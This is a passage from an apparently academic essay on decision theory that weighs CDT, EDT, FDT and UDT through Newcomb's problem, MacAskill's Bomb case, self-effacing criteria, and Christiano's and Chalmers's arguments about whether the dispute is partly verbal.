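### Bensinger's case that MIRI proposes a criterion

Bensinger denies that MIRI's researchers are mainly comparing procedures. He distinguishes rules that specify what an agent should do, however she works it out, from rules that specify the mental steps she should take. An instruction to maximise everyone's welfare is a rule of the first kind, and a particular algorithm for doing so is of the second. He says MIRI cares mainly about what agents do, and that this is why its theory is called "functional" decision theory.

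This shows that FDT is more than a description of software, but not that it is a criterion in Garfinkel's sense. A rule that an elevator must never move with its doors open specifies a result without giving steps for achieving it, yet it is still a design requirement, not a claim about what makes an elevator's behavior rational. Bensinger himself suggests separating the question of whether a theory makes a claim about what agents should do from the question of whether it concerns a procedure or a more general criterion.

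He also argues that philosophers use the same methods as MIRI. Joyce and Arntzenius responded to CDT's unstable advice in Death in Damascus with step-by-step accounts of how an agent should deliberate. Philosophers also reject simple versions of EDT because they do badly in the smoking case. So MIRI's interest in algorithms and performance does not show that it is studying a different subject.

Bensinger is right that working out an algorithm can reveal what a criterion implies, as he says it has for MIRI. But the smoking case is a weaker precedent than he suggests, because comparing acts and comparing theories both favor smoking there. In Newcomb's problem the two comparisons favor different choices, so a philosopher who criticizes EDT for its performance need not accept MIRI's performance-based criticism of CDT.

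Bensinger's broadest argument is that what makes a decision good does not depend on whether a brain or a machine makes it. The rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, and we switch freely between mental arithmetic and a calculator. He likewise sees no deep difference between a person who builds an AI, an AI that builds another, and someone who improves her own reasoning for later use. He adds that people such as Dai are making claims about how humans should decide. If technology allowed minds to be copied, supporters of CDT could face a real twin prisoner's dilemma, and by their theory they should defect.

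Garfinkel agrees that the question is the same for brains and machines, but says he was instead distinguishing the question of which acts are rational from the question of which procedure it would be best to have. We can ask both questions about either kind of agent.

The comparison with arithmetic supports Garfinkel. A calculator works correctly if it displays the correct sum, and the sum is correct regardless of how anyone calculates it. If decisions were like sums, we would need to know which decisions are correct before we could say which procedure is correct. Bensinger could avoid this by agreeing with Gauthier that acts, unlike beliefs, have no standard of correctness apart from a good way of deliberating. But then he could not rely on the comparison with arithmetic.

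### What each author claims

Greene clearly intends a criterion for acts. He presents success-first theories as "accounts of rational decision", and his formula states which act is rational.

Soares and Levinstein also treat FDT as a criterion of rightness. They describe EDT and CDT as the leading "theories of rational action" and offer FDT as avoiding the counterexamples to both. In one counterexample, they call an act optimal even though CDT rules it out, so they must be disagreeing with CDT about acts.

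Yudkowsky and Soares are harder to classify. They doubt that CDT and EDT are correct theories of rationality, and they also doubt that these theories are useful in practice. They define a rational agent as one who follows a certain procedure. This definition combines a claim about rationality with a description of how to decide. Garfinkel thinks it is understandable that philosophers read their paper as proposing a criterion of rightness, because its abstract presents FDT as a normative principle.

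Some people at MIRI had the design specification in mind. Buck Shlegeris, who worked there at the time, suggested that academic decision theorists lacked enthusiasm for its work because they cared less about how to write down a theory that would get good results if he built an agent that used it. Bensinger did not consider designing such an agent the main reason for the research.

These differences affect how much the success of FDT's followers can prove. Their success is directly relevant if FDT is a design specification and the test resembles the situations the agent will face. If FDT is a criterion for acts, its defenders also have to show that acts are rational when a successful way of deciding recommends them. Greene argues for this by claiming that rationality should not be a hindrance, but Yudkowsky and Soares mostly rely on how strange it would be to hide the correct theory from one's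 daughter.

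## Self-effacing criteria and the Bomb case

Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange that parents might have to hide the correct theory of rationality from their daughter. A causal theorist can accept that parents might have to do this. The causal criterion of rightness, R_CDT, implies that an agent who will meet predictors should not adopt P_CDT, the procedure of applying that criterion. R_CDT is therefore self-effacing, and the success of one-boxers refutes it only if a true criterion of rightness cannot be self-effacing.

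### The premise that carries the argument

In his debate with Bensinger, Garfinkel set out the steps that would lead from the poverty of CDT's followers to the conclusion that CDT is false:

1. Over their lifetimes, agents who follow P_CDT earn less expected utility than agents who follow certain other procedures.
2. Agents should follow whichever procedure will earn them the most expected utility over their lifetimes.
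3. So agents should not follow P_CDT.
4. The true criterion of rightness is not self-effacing: if agents should not follow P_X, then R_X is false.
5. So R_CDT is false.

Causal theorists accept the first step, at least for a world with enough predictors. In *Realism and Rationality* (2019), Garfinkel is confident that none of them would build P_CDT into an AI that will face Newcomb problems and cannot rewrite itself.

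The second step doesn't specify how to measure expected utility. If we measure it by what adopting a procedure would cause, R_CDT supports the step. A causal theorist can therefore accept the first three steps and still hold that taking both boxes is rational once the predictor has filled them. Only the fourth step, which Garfinkel calls "No Self-Effacement", rules this out, and he sees no support for it except intuition.

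Gauthier's early argument for keeping agreements also depends on No Self-Effacement. Darwall (1986) explains in *Rational Agent, Rational Act* that Gauthier started from the claim that agents should accept his theory and inferred that it is correct.

R_CDT can even make it impossible to act rationally throughout. Garfinkel describes a Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor in which the agent can first have brain surgery that commits her to one-boxing. According to R_CDT, it is irrational to decline the surgery, since having it would bring her a million dollars. But if she has it, she will take one box, which is also irrational. She therefore acts irrationally either way, unless we say that after the surgery she no longer has a choice.

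### Parfit's defense of self-effacing theories

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that a theory can have such consequences and still be true. He discussed the self-interest theory, which he rejected for other reasons. *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (2010) quotes two of the theory's claims: that each of us has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and that it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself.

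One of Parfit's examples is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works until she is exhausted and depressed. She would be better off if she stopped earlier, but she would do that only if she cared less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would be worse. The self-interest theory implies that she should keep her strong desire, and also that she acts irrationally when it makes her overwork. Parfit saw no inconsistency here, because the theory gives Kate the aim of making her life go well, and she achieves that aim better by being someone who sometimes acts against it. Her life might even go best if she believed a different theory. That would give her a reason to change her beliefs, but it would not be evidence that the self-interest theory is false.

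Some people call such behavior "rational irrationality". In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill thinks the phrase is misleading because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational. On his view, the act is irrational but the disposition that leads to it is rational.

We can strengthen Parfit's case by imagining a demon who ruins anyone who follows the true criterion's procedure, whichever criterion that is. If the true criterion evaluates acts by their expected results, it will imply that nobody should follow its procedure. No Self-Effacement would then imply that the true criterion is false, so the principle cannot hold without exceptions. Its supporters could restrict it to fair cases, as Greene does when he excludes rewards that refer to an agent's theory. Newcomb's problem would count as fair, so the restricted principle would still count against R_CDT.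 The restriction also has a rationale, since the demon's victims suffer because of the procedure they follow, whatever they choose, while two-boxers lose the million because of what they would choose.

Moral philosophers have discussed the same issue at length. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, notes that many consequentialists use the distinction between criteria and procedures to answer the charge that their theory defeats itself. Garfinkel adds that people often react badly to someone who reasons like a utilitarian, but that few philosophers think this shows that utilitarianism is false. He quotes the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on consequentialism, according to which criteria can be "self-effacing without being self-refuting".

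The comparison with utilitarianism is not exact, because two-boxers do badly even if they apply their criterion perfectly. But Parfit also considered moral cases of this kind. A mother who loves her child may help him when she could have done more good for a stranger. A consequentialist can say that she acts wrongly, but out of a love it would be wrong for her to lose. Parfit called this "blameless wrongdoing".

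Hooker has doubts about such a division. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, he argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules. He thinks it can be problematic to do this while denying that rules have any role in what makes acts right. The precedents from ethics therefore show that someone can believe a self-effacing criterion without contradicting herself, but self-effacement may still make a criterion less plausible.

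### Why no criterion can satisfy both principles

Garfinkel tentatively prefers R_CDT to R_UDT because of a principle he calls "Don't Make Things Worse", which is that it is not rational to take a decision that would definitely make things worse. On the self-interest theory, it is similarly irrational for a person to do what he believes will be worse for him. Kate's case shows that someone can accept a principle of this kind along with self-effacement.

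MacAskill proposes a closely related principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will get her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. One might object that a reasonable person is never completely certain of anything. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle about near certainty would work just as well.

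Guaranteed Payoffs and Don't Make Things Worse differ in the original version of Newcomb's problem. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking one box leaves the agent $1,000 poorer than taking both would, so one-boxing violates Don't Make Things Worse if we judge an act by what it causes. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, because she can't see what is in the box. A supporter of EDT can therefore accept Guaranteed Payoffs but has to reject Don't Make Things Worse, at least on this causal reading. Guaranteed Payoffs is the better premise for an argument against FDT, since it doesn't already exclude everyone who one-boxes.

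Don't Make Things Worse conflicts with No Self-Effacement. Garfinkel states the second principle slightly differently here, as the claim that if a criterion implies it is rational to commit to a procedure, then that procedure produces only rational acts. Suppose a perfect predictor runs the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Before the prediction, an agent who would otherwise take both boxes can commit herself to leaving the $1,000 if she sees a full box.

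1. If she commits herself, she will find the million. If she declines, she will find the large box empty and leave with $1,000.
2. Declining would definitely make things worse, so by Don't Make Things Worse it is irrational to decline. The rational choice is to commit herself.
3. She then sees two full boxes, and her procedure leads her to leave the $1,000.
4. The money is already in the boxes, so leaving $1,000 behind definitely makes things worse. By Don't Make Things Worse, this is irrational.
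5. It was rational for her to commit to the procedure, so by No Self-Effacement everything it leads her to do is rational, including leaving the $1,000.

The last two steps contradict each other, so no criterion can satisfy both principles here. If the predictor sometimes made mistakes, declining would probably make things worse, but it might not. The second step would then also need the premise that it is rational to make a commitment with a much higher expected value. R_CDT, R_UDT and their main rivals all imply this premise.

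A supporter of FDT could deny the fourth step. Bensinger points out that when the predictor is perfect, nobody can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If that outcome was never possible, the agent loses nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. But this changes what "make things worse" means. People who find the principle obvious are usually thinking about what an act would bring about given what is already in the boxes.

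The conflict also undermines one of Bensinger's arguments. He notes that son-of-CDT, the procedure a CDT agent would adopt if it could rewrite itself, sometimes chooses acts that definitely make things worse, and he argues that CDT therefore loses the feature that made it attractive. Garfinkel agrees that some of son-of-CDT's choices are irrational if Don't Make Things Worse is true. But to conclude that R_CDT is false, Bensinger would also have to assume No Self-Effacement, and he can't consistently rely on both principles.

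### The Bomb case

MacAskill designed his Bomb case to make violating Guaranteed Payoffs look as bad as possible. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if the agent takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion (10^24) predictions. The predictor left a note explaining that she expected the agent to take Right and therefore put a bomb in Left.

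The agent is the last person in the universe. She is happy, and she knows she will never meet anyone else or face another prediction, so she has no reputation to protect and can't gain anything later by taking Left now.

FDT recommends Left. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory on the grounds that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision function. If that function returned "Left" when given a visible bomb, the predictor's simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and the predictor would not have put a bomb in the left box.

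Let V be the amount of money at which the agent values her life. Before the prediction, the two policies compare as follows:

| What she would do on seeing a bomb | Chance that she sees one | What happens if she does | Average cost of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 1 in 10^24 | She dies | V ÷ 10^24 |
| Take Right | Almost certain | She pays $100 | About $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy if V ÷ 10^24 is less than $100, or V is less than about $10^26. If she values her life at $10 million, the policy costs her an average of $10^-17. If a trillion trillion agents had this policy, on average one would burn to death and the rest would each save $100. An FDT agent who valued her life at more than $10^26 would take Right, as would one who thought no sum could compensate her for losing it.

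Once the agent sees the bomb, taking Left means certain death and taking Right costs $100, so CDT and EDT both recommend Right. MacAskill considers FDT's advice to take Left far less plausible than even the worst advice that CDT or EDT gives.

The story leaves out what the simulated agent sees. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that if the simulated agent sees no bomb, the prediction doesn't depend on how the real agent would respond to one. An agent who sees a bomb can then take Right without affecting the prediction, and updateless decision theory also recommends this. The theories give different recommendations only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

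But if it does, the agent may not be able to tell whether she is the simulation. Another commenter thinks she almost certainly is, and so should take Left. A selfish agent, though, could reason that if she is a simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she has chosen, so her choice doesn't matter to her, while if she is real, taking Left will kill her. On this reasoning, she should take Right. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter who raised the point thinks this may be a defect in a theory for people, who plausibly care about themselves in this way, but not in a theory for designing an AI.

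### The gambler who has already lost

Demski compares an agent who objects to taking Left with a gambler who has just lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor. The gambler may complain that the bet looks foolish now, but it was still a good bet. A MIRI employee similarly says we should not call people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

These comparisons support the policy of taking Left, which MacAskill's critics and supporters can agree was a good one to have. They are less helpful for judging the act of taking Left, because the gambler and the passengers chose before things went wrong, while the agent in Bomb still has a choice when she sees the bomb. She is more like a gambler who has lost and could walk away without paying.

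The same MIRI employee gives a case of this kind. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. If she calls it correctly, she can demand $2, and if not, she owes $1 but can back out. The predictor pays her winnings only if he predicts that she would have paid her losses. People who would pay their losses make an average of $0.50 a bet (0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1), and people who would back out get nothing. An agent who has just lost knows that paying will cost her $1 and bring her nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs implies that she should back out.

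Many people will think that she should pay, perhaps partly because they think people should honor their debts. The same may be true of Parfit's hitchhiker, who also violates Guaranteed Payoffs if he pays the driver. Still, her case shows that the principle rules out more than burning to death to save $100.

Demski also describes the disagreement in terms of game trees, which show every choice an agent might face. FDT picks the strategy that is best when judged from the start of the tree. CDT also requires the strategy to be best from each later point onward, including points the agent was very unlikely to reach. In Bomb, taking Left is the best strategy from the start but fails this further requirement. This makes the difference precise, but leaves open which requirement rationality involves. Wei Dai traces the conflict to a change in what the agent cares about once she has seen the bomb.

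*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes treating the reason to take Left as one from outside decision theory, such as a reason to cooperate with one's past self. This would make the advice less paradoxical, because people often accept a worse outcome for themselves to cooperate with someone. But if the agent values cooperating with her past self, taking Left gets her something she wants, so it may no longer be the worse option. If she doesn't, she still needs a reason to take Left. MacAskill's agent has made no promise to anyone, and few people would think they owed it to their past selves to burn to death.

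### What the intuition is about

Another reply to Bomb is that it exploits our poor grasp of tiny probabilities. A commenter imagines a button that gives you $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. The commenter expects most people to refuse to press it, though the payoffs are like those in Bomb and there is no predictor. To avoid this problem, the commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable.

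Suppose she is wrong 1% of the time. A policy of taking Left then costs an average of $10, while a policy of taking Right costs about $100. An agent who finds the fine in Left must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100. Taking Left in this case seems more stubborn than mad, so the horror of the original case probably does exaggerate our reaction. But taking Left still costs the agent an extra $900 for nothing, and Guaranteed Payoffs still rules it out.

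A participant in Garfinkel's debate with Bensinger questioned whether the intuition behind Don't Make Things Worse is really about acts. R_CDT recommends committing to procedures that will sometimes make things worse, so if the intuition is also about procedures, it counts partly against R_CDT.

Garfinkel answered that his intuition is mainly about acts. He compared Don't Make Things Worse with a principle against committing to any policy that will sometimes make things worse in the future, and found the second much weaker. In his version of the Bomb case, a predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box if he expects the agent to open it, and a bomb if he doesn't. Opening the box after seeing a bomb seems deeply irrational to Garfinkel. But if the agent could take a pill before the prediction that would turn her into someone who would open it, taking the pill seems rational to him,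 even though it might later lead her to kill herself.

The participant replied that other versions of the principle sound just as obvious as Garfinkel's. One is that a rational person would not make a decision that would definitely make things worse. We notice that being a rational person might differ from acting rationally at each moment only once we think about predictors. This weakens the appeal to intuition, since people who first accepted the principle probably weren't distinguishing acts from persons. But Garfinkel's pill case draws the distinction explicitly, and anyone who still reacts as he does has an intuition about the act alone.

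### Whether anything else could decide

Garfinkel doesn't know what people could appeal to other than intuition. Bensinger's main argument is that FDT gets more utility, but in Bomb this depends on whether we assess utility from before the prediction or from the moment the agent sees the bomb.

Bensinger also asks why Don't Make Things Worse should carry weight. People might value following it for its own sake, but he doubts they value it enough to outweigh everything else they could gain. Following it might also help them get other things they want, but he thinks it doesn't. We can ask the same about No Self-Effacement. If its appeal is that agents do better with a procedure other than P_CDT, a causal theorist already accepts this and can follow her own theory's advice to adopt that procedure.

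Simplicity is a better reason to favor No Self-Effacement. Demski thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should lead to the best acts. If he is right, we can evaluate all three together and never have to tell someone to become irrational. But a bad criterion can also avoid self-effacement. A criterion that counts every act as rational avoids it, because no procedure could produce an irrational act. The principle can therefore help us choose between criteria only after we have found other reasons to take them seriously.

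The purpose of a criterion may also matter. Someone who wants a single standard to teach, follow and judge people by has a reason to reject one that she would have to teach her children to ignore. That reason doesn't apply if she only wants to know which act an agent's reasons best support at a given moment, and she will then find it hard to believe that they support taking the bomb.

The participant who questioned Garfinkel's intuition compared the conflict to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no system for combining ranked votes can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Few people conclude that one voting system must still be the correct one. Garfinkel replied that when two beliefs about something conflict, we often give up one and still believe the thing exists. Someone who realises that a politician can't be both incompetent and successfully carrying out an evil plan doesn't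 conclude that there is no politician. The participant answered that we have plenty of other evidence that the politician exists, but no comparable reason to expect exactly one correct criterion. Both sides can agree that CDT never recommends making things worse and that UDT is the better general policy. The participant asked whether they would then have anything left to argue about.

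## Christiano's argument that the dispute is partly verbal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that people who agree about which policies do best have few facts left to argue about. He explained this view when Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked him in an interview why philosophers had shown so little interest in updateless theories. Christiano answered that much of the disagreement over these theories is about which questions to ask and how to use words such as "right".

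### Two separate disagreements

Christiano prefers to classify decision theories along two axes. One separates causal from evidential theories, and the other separates theories that update on observations from updateless ones. He rejects placing the theories on a single line running from CDT through EDT to UDT.

| | Updates on observations | Updateless |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | CDT | Yudkowsky's view, as Christiano classifies it |
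| Evidential | EDT | UDT with conditional probabilities, which Wei Dai prefers |

Christiano considers the disagreement about updatelessness largely semantic, but he does not say the same of the dispute between causal and evidential theories. He thinks that nearly everyone is uncertain about that dispute, and that it doesn't neatly separate philosophers from the "rationalists", the online community in which UDT developed. Most philosophers favor CDT, but not overwhelmingly, and he guesses that a modest majority of ordinary people would cooperate with a twin. The two communities differ much more about updatelessness.

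Christiano's box leaves out Scott Garrabrant's question of whether an agent should think of herself as an algorithm or as a physical object. Yudkowsky's theory is "causal" in that it uses counterfactuals, but it also treats a past prediction as depending on the agent's decision function, which ordinary causal theorists do not accept. A dispute between CDT and FDT can therefore involve more than updating, and Christiano's diagnosis would cover only part of it.

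### The argument from what to build

His argument has five steps:

1. Someone who wants to build an AI has to decide how it will make decisions.
2. Building an AI is an act, so causal theorists evaluate it by its effects. An AI that always applied CDT would have bad effects, so they would not recommend building one.
3. Everyone who considers the question carefully will therefore want an AI that is more updateless.
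4. The same is true of people. Most causal theorists would agree that, if they could, they should stop doing what they call right and become the kind of person they would want to be.
5. So the two sides agree about what to build and what to become. They differ about which questions are interesting and how to use the word "right".

Christiano finds a verbal disagreement less alarming than a factual one, because two communities that rarely talk can use a word differently without much harm. He admits that philosophers have not thought much about AI design, but he doesn't think any of them could defend building an AI that uses CDT.

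He still thinks decision theory has practical implications. As a first approximation, he suggests that people consider what would have happened if others had expected them to decide as they do. For example, someone who knows a secret might do good by revealing it, but if people had expected her to reveal secrets, nobody would have told her this one. He guesses that decision theory explains about a third of the variation in such choices, and says that much of that third comes from complicated analysis rather than the core philosophical issues.

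Christiano also mentions a disagreement that might be about facts. When Parfit's hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, he could wonder whether he is really there or exists only in the mind of the driver, who is still predicting what the hitchhiker would do. Christiano takes this possibility more seriously than most people because he is more willing to attribute consciousness to imagined people.

The answer could change what CDT recommends. Let s be the hitchhiker's probability that he is the imagined one, and suppose he cares about the real hitchhiker as much as about himself. If he is imagined, paying will lead the driver to rescue the real hitchhiker, whose life is worth $1,000,000. If he is real, paying will only cost him $1,000. CDT then recommends paying if:

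s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

This is true if s is more than about 0.1%. Two causal theorists who mean the same thing by "right" could therefore disagree about whether to pay, because one thinks imagined people might be conscious and the other does not.

### Chalmers's test

In an example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

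The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. A dispute is partly verbal if it also involves some other disagreement. To find out which kind we have, he proposes a "method of elimination":

1. Ban the suspicious word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
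3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there is none, it usually is.

When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two new ones. For the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, we could define them as follows:

- An act is **rational₁** if it has the best expected effects, given what the agent now knows.
- An act is **rational₂** if it belongs to the policy that looks best from her starting probabilities.

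If an agent sees two full boxes, taking both is rational₁ and taking one is rational₂. A causal theorist and a supporter of UDT can accept both statements. They can also agree that people who would leave the $1,000 behind end up much richer on average, and that anyone who sees two full boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both. So far, the test supports Christiano's claim that the dispute is partly verbal.

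The two might insist that they still disagree about which of these is really rationality. Chalmers doubts that anything important depends on the answer in most such disputes. For example, astronomers who agree about Pluto's size and orbit learn nothing more about it by deciding whether it is a planet.

But Chalmers makes an exception for some basic concepts. Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about which acts are right. If we ban "right", they can still argue about what people ought to do. If we also ban "ought" and every other moral word, they may be unable to state their disagreement at all. Chalmers doesn't conclude that the disagreement is verbal, because they may have run out of words. He calls this a "bedrock" dispute, one about a concept so basic that no simpler terms could clarify it. He thinks such disputes are rare, and he admits that he can't refute someone who denies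 that any concepts are more basic than others.

We can't use the method to tell whether "rational" is like "planet" or like "ought", because in both cases the parties end up with nothing to say. It helps to ask whether they would do anything differently.

### With the bomb in view

Even without the words "rational", "right" and "should", a causal theorist can advise the agent in MacAskill's Bomb case to pay $100 and take Right, and a supporter of FDT can advise her to take Left, where she can see the bomb. She can't follow both, and her life depends on which she follows. The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet is different, because Pluto's orbit stays the same whatever astronomers call it.

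Chalmers points out that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive dispute between another. "Taking Left is rational" is an example. One person may say it because Left belongs to the best policy, while admitting that she would take Right and advise anyone else to do the same. Her disagreement with the causal theorist is only about the word "rational". Someone who says it because she would take Left disagrees with the causal theorist about what to do.

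Christiano's argument doesn't settle this second disagreement, because it concerns what to build or become before the bomb appears. He says that updateless theories recommend actions that are bad for people in their present situation but good for them in others. He adds that people who have thought about such cases for a long time have had more opportunity to reason themselves into acting this way. Studying decision theory may have been their way of making a commitment, but an agent who has made no commitment still has to choose a box.

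The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a view close to Christiano's about Parfit's hitchhiker. Everyone agrees it is better to be someone who pays, and that the hitchhiker should commit himself to paying if he can. As far as Carlsmith can tell, people disagree only about whether to call paying "rational" or an irrational act that follows from a rational disposition. He doubts much depends on this, partly because he is inclined to think there are no objective facts about what people should do.

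Carlsmith, however, doesn't think the difficulty is only about words. The hitchhiker still has to pay or not pay, and similar cases can cause a serious conflict within a person. In one example, someone has a button that will destroy the world. Aliens want to invade, but they would stay away if they predicted that she would respond by pressing it. They predict that she won't, and the invasion begins. She thinks being enslaved is better than dying, but being free is far better than either. It would have been useful to be someone who would press the button. Now she has to decide whether to press it, and choosing a definition of "rational" won't help her. Carlsmith notes that people who control real nuclear weapons face a similar problem.

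### When the correlation is older than the machine

Causal theorists can agree that nobody should build an AI that uses CDT without agreeing to build one that uses UDT. Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at MIRI, thought Christiano might be too charitable to decision theorists. He pointed out that a CDT agent choosing a procedure for an AI would choose son-of-CDT. Ben Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to CDT, replied that he wouldn't build AI systems that consistently follow it. He knew a few other supporters of CDT, and as far as he knew, none of them would either. This small sample is some evidence for Christiano's second step, but it doesn't address Shlegeris's point about son-of-CDT.

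A variation on counterfactual mugging shows how the designs could differ. An engineer is about to build a machine whose winnings she will keep. Yesterday, a reliable predictor forecast what kind of machine she would build, and then tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, he would have given her machine $10,000, provided he had predicted that it would pay him $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and the engineer knows this. Tomorrow the predictor will ask her machine for $100.

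| Point of view | Build a machine that pays | Build a machine that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| What she knows now | −$100 | $0 |
| Before the coin toss | $4,950, as in the original problem | $0 |

An engineer who takes account of the coin toss will build a machine that refuses to pay, while an updateless engineer will build one that pays. If the predictor were going to study the finished machine before tossing the coin, both engineers would build one that pays.

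We can ask, without using "rational" or "right", which machine she will build, and the two sides still give different answers. They disagree about updating, the axis Christiano calls semantic. His claim that everyone wants a more updateless AI can still be true, because even son-of-CDT ignores some of what it observes after it is built. But people who agree about how a machine should treat information it receives after they build it may still disagree about how it should treat information they already have.

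The same thing happens with causal and evidential decision theory. Suppose two engineers with the same training each write a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against the other's program, with the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's twin case. Each engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will make the same choice as she does. An evidential engineer calculates an expected payoff of 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting, so she writes a program that cooperates. A causal engineer writes one that defects, because defecting adds 1 to her program's payoff whatever the other engineer does.

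If the engineers' choices were unrelated, both theories would recommend a program that defects. So the theories disagree here only when the designers' own choices are correlated. An AI that rewrites itself after someone has copied it is a clear example, and people with similar training may be a weaker example.

Christiano's argument also applies to some disputes that he doesn't call semantic. In the original Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential theorists who build a machine before the prediction will both make it take one box. If agreement about what to build were enough to make a dispute semantic, their dispute about the two boxes would be semantic too. The deciding factor in these examples is whether the prediction or correlation comes before or after the design, and this can matter on either axis.

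Carlsmith thinks the dispute between CDT and its rivals is substantive, for a reason that doesn't depend on what anyone would build. He imagines a deterministic AI and a perfect copy of it in distant rooms, receiving exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself. Each also has a whiteboard, and whatever one AI writes on its board, the other will write too.

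Carlsmith concludes that each AI in effect controls what the other does, without causally influencing it. If an AI is 99% sure that its copy will keep the $1,000, CDT values cooperating at only $10,000. But the copy will do whatever the AI does, so an AI that cooperates is certain to receive $1,000,000. Carlsmith thinks this is a direct argument for cooperating, and that it is as good after the copying as before. By contrast, he doubts it matters much whether we call the hitchhiker's payment rational.

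The two sides may also use "control" differently. A causal theorist can agree that the whiteboards will match and still deny that either AI controls the other's board. Without the word, the two sides may agree about everything that will appear on the boards. But they still disagree about what to do, since Carlsmith would send the million and the causal theorist would keep the thousand.

### What to praise and teach

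A causal theorist whose students will face predictors has a reason to teach them to take one box, and a supporter of UDT would teach them the same. The causal theorist will add that taking one box is irrational at the time of the choice, and the supporter of UDT will deny this. But if neither uses the word "rational", their lessons may be identical.

They may still have to argue about the word "rational", because it can influence what students do. Suppose a hundred students would leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If they hear that this is irrational, one of them may start taking both boxes. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, this costs that student an average of $979,000, or $9,790 per student across the class. A causal theorist who wants her students to do well therefore has some reason to call one-boxing rational in front of them, even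 if she believes it isn't.

If she would rather not mislead them, she could instead teach them to distinguish the best act from the best policy, and call neither "rational". This would probably remove much of the confusion, but people would still want to know which to follow when they conflict.

Chalmers borrows C. S. Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for questions about what words ought to mean. The accepted meaning of an important word affects which questions we notice and which conclusions seem natural to us, though perfect reasoners might not care which word goes with which concept. Chalmers thinks the argument about Pluto was really about whether "planet" should include it, given the word's scientific and cultural uses. The meaning of "rational" matters much more, because people usually take the word as a compliment and "irrational" as a criticism.

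### Two objections to calling the dispute semantic

Garfinkel denies that any of these distinctions is purely semantic. The criteria R_CDT and R_UDT are incompatible accounts of what makes a decision rational. He agrees with Christiano that the choice between them may have little practical importance, because building an AI that takes one box seems rational under both. But he thinks there can still be a true answer, unless there are no objective facts about rationality.

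This leaves a gap in Christiano's argument. Two people can agree to take an umbrella even though one expects rain and the other expects strong sun. Similarly, causal theorists and supporters of UDT can agree about what to build but really disagree about which acts are rational. To rule this out, Christiano also has to show that they mean different things by "rational" or "right". That is plausible for an AI researcher who only wants to know which design will work well, but less plausible for someone who accepts R_UDT, since she is trying to answer the same question as a supporter of R_CDT.

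People can accept different decision theories and still use "should" in the same sense. In *Decision Theory*, Charlow argues that an account of the meaning of "should" and "ought" ought to be neutral about every normative question. He discusses this inference: if your fellow prisoner defects, you should defect; if they cooperate, you should defect; so whatever they do, you should defect.

An evidential theorist playing against her twin would accept both premises but reject the conclusion. If the meaning of "should" guaranteed the inference, she would be making a mistake about English. On Charlow's view, a theory of meaning should explain how people with different normative views can all use "should" competently, without implying which of them is right. So she and the causal theorist may understand the word equally well and disagree about what to do.

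Bensinger has a different objection. Christiano says causal theorists would like to be able to stop doing what they call right. Bensinger thinks many philosophers who feel trapped by rationality in this way could escape by finding the mistake in the reasoning behind their idea of it. He suspects the mistake involves confused concepts of control, choice and counterfactuals, which examples with predictors and copies help to expose.

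A causal theorist can reply that she isn't confused about any of the cases. Bensinger has to show that her view rests on a mistake, and her wish to be a different kind of person doesn't show this. A stronger reply for him is that people such as Dai give humans different advice from causal theorists, because that disagreement remains after we separate the senses of "right".

Bensinger adds that even if Christiano is right, philosophers should still study the dispute, because showing that arguments are merely verbal is a typical task of analytic philosophy. This is a good reply to anyone who would use Christiano's claim to dismiss academic decision theory, but it doesn't count against the claim.

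### Arguing about how to use "rational"

Two people may really disagree even when they mean different things by a word. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, discuss an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, though they reject the stereotypes it relies on. A missionary visits an island whose inhabitants, like him, use "good" as a general term of praise. They apply it to people who collect many scalps, and he applies it to people who are meek and gentle. Hare thought that the missionary and the islanders clearly disagree, and concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good".

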